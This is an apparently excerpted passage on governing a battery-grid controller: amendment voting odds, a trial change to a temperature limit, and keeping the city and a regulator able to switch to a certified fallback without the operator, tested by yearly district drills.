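| Amendment rule | 9 of 9 | Never | Not tried |

A clause may have stayed the same because it is a good one, so the parties should also record which proposals failed and why. If unanimous votes still pass good amendments 63% of the time, five good proposals in a row will fail by chance less than 1% of the time. If five in a row do fail, the delegates should suspect that someone is blocking change or that the voting rule no longer suits the group.

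For the trial, they could lower the limit on one test battery from 45 to 44.9 °C and then restore it. Both changes should go through every step, including the vote, translation, new certificate, signatures and installation. If lowering the limit takes 110 days, a 90-day temporary limit could run out 20 days before a permanent one was ready. Because a change of 0.1 °C costs nobody money, the trial tests the procedure but not the parties' willingness to agree.

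The last check is whether anyone can stop the controller without the consent of those who gain from it. The operator earns money for as long as it runs, so the city and a regulator should each be able to switch the grid to a certified fallback without the operator's signature. A working switch becomes less useful if the city closes its old power stations because the batteries have made them unnecessary, since stopping the controller could then cause a blackout. The parties should therefore run the grid on the fallback for a day each year, starting with one district at a time. If a district can't get through the day, they need to pay for more backup before they can safely threaten to stop the controller.
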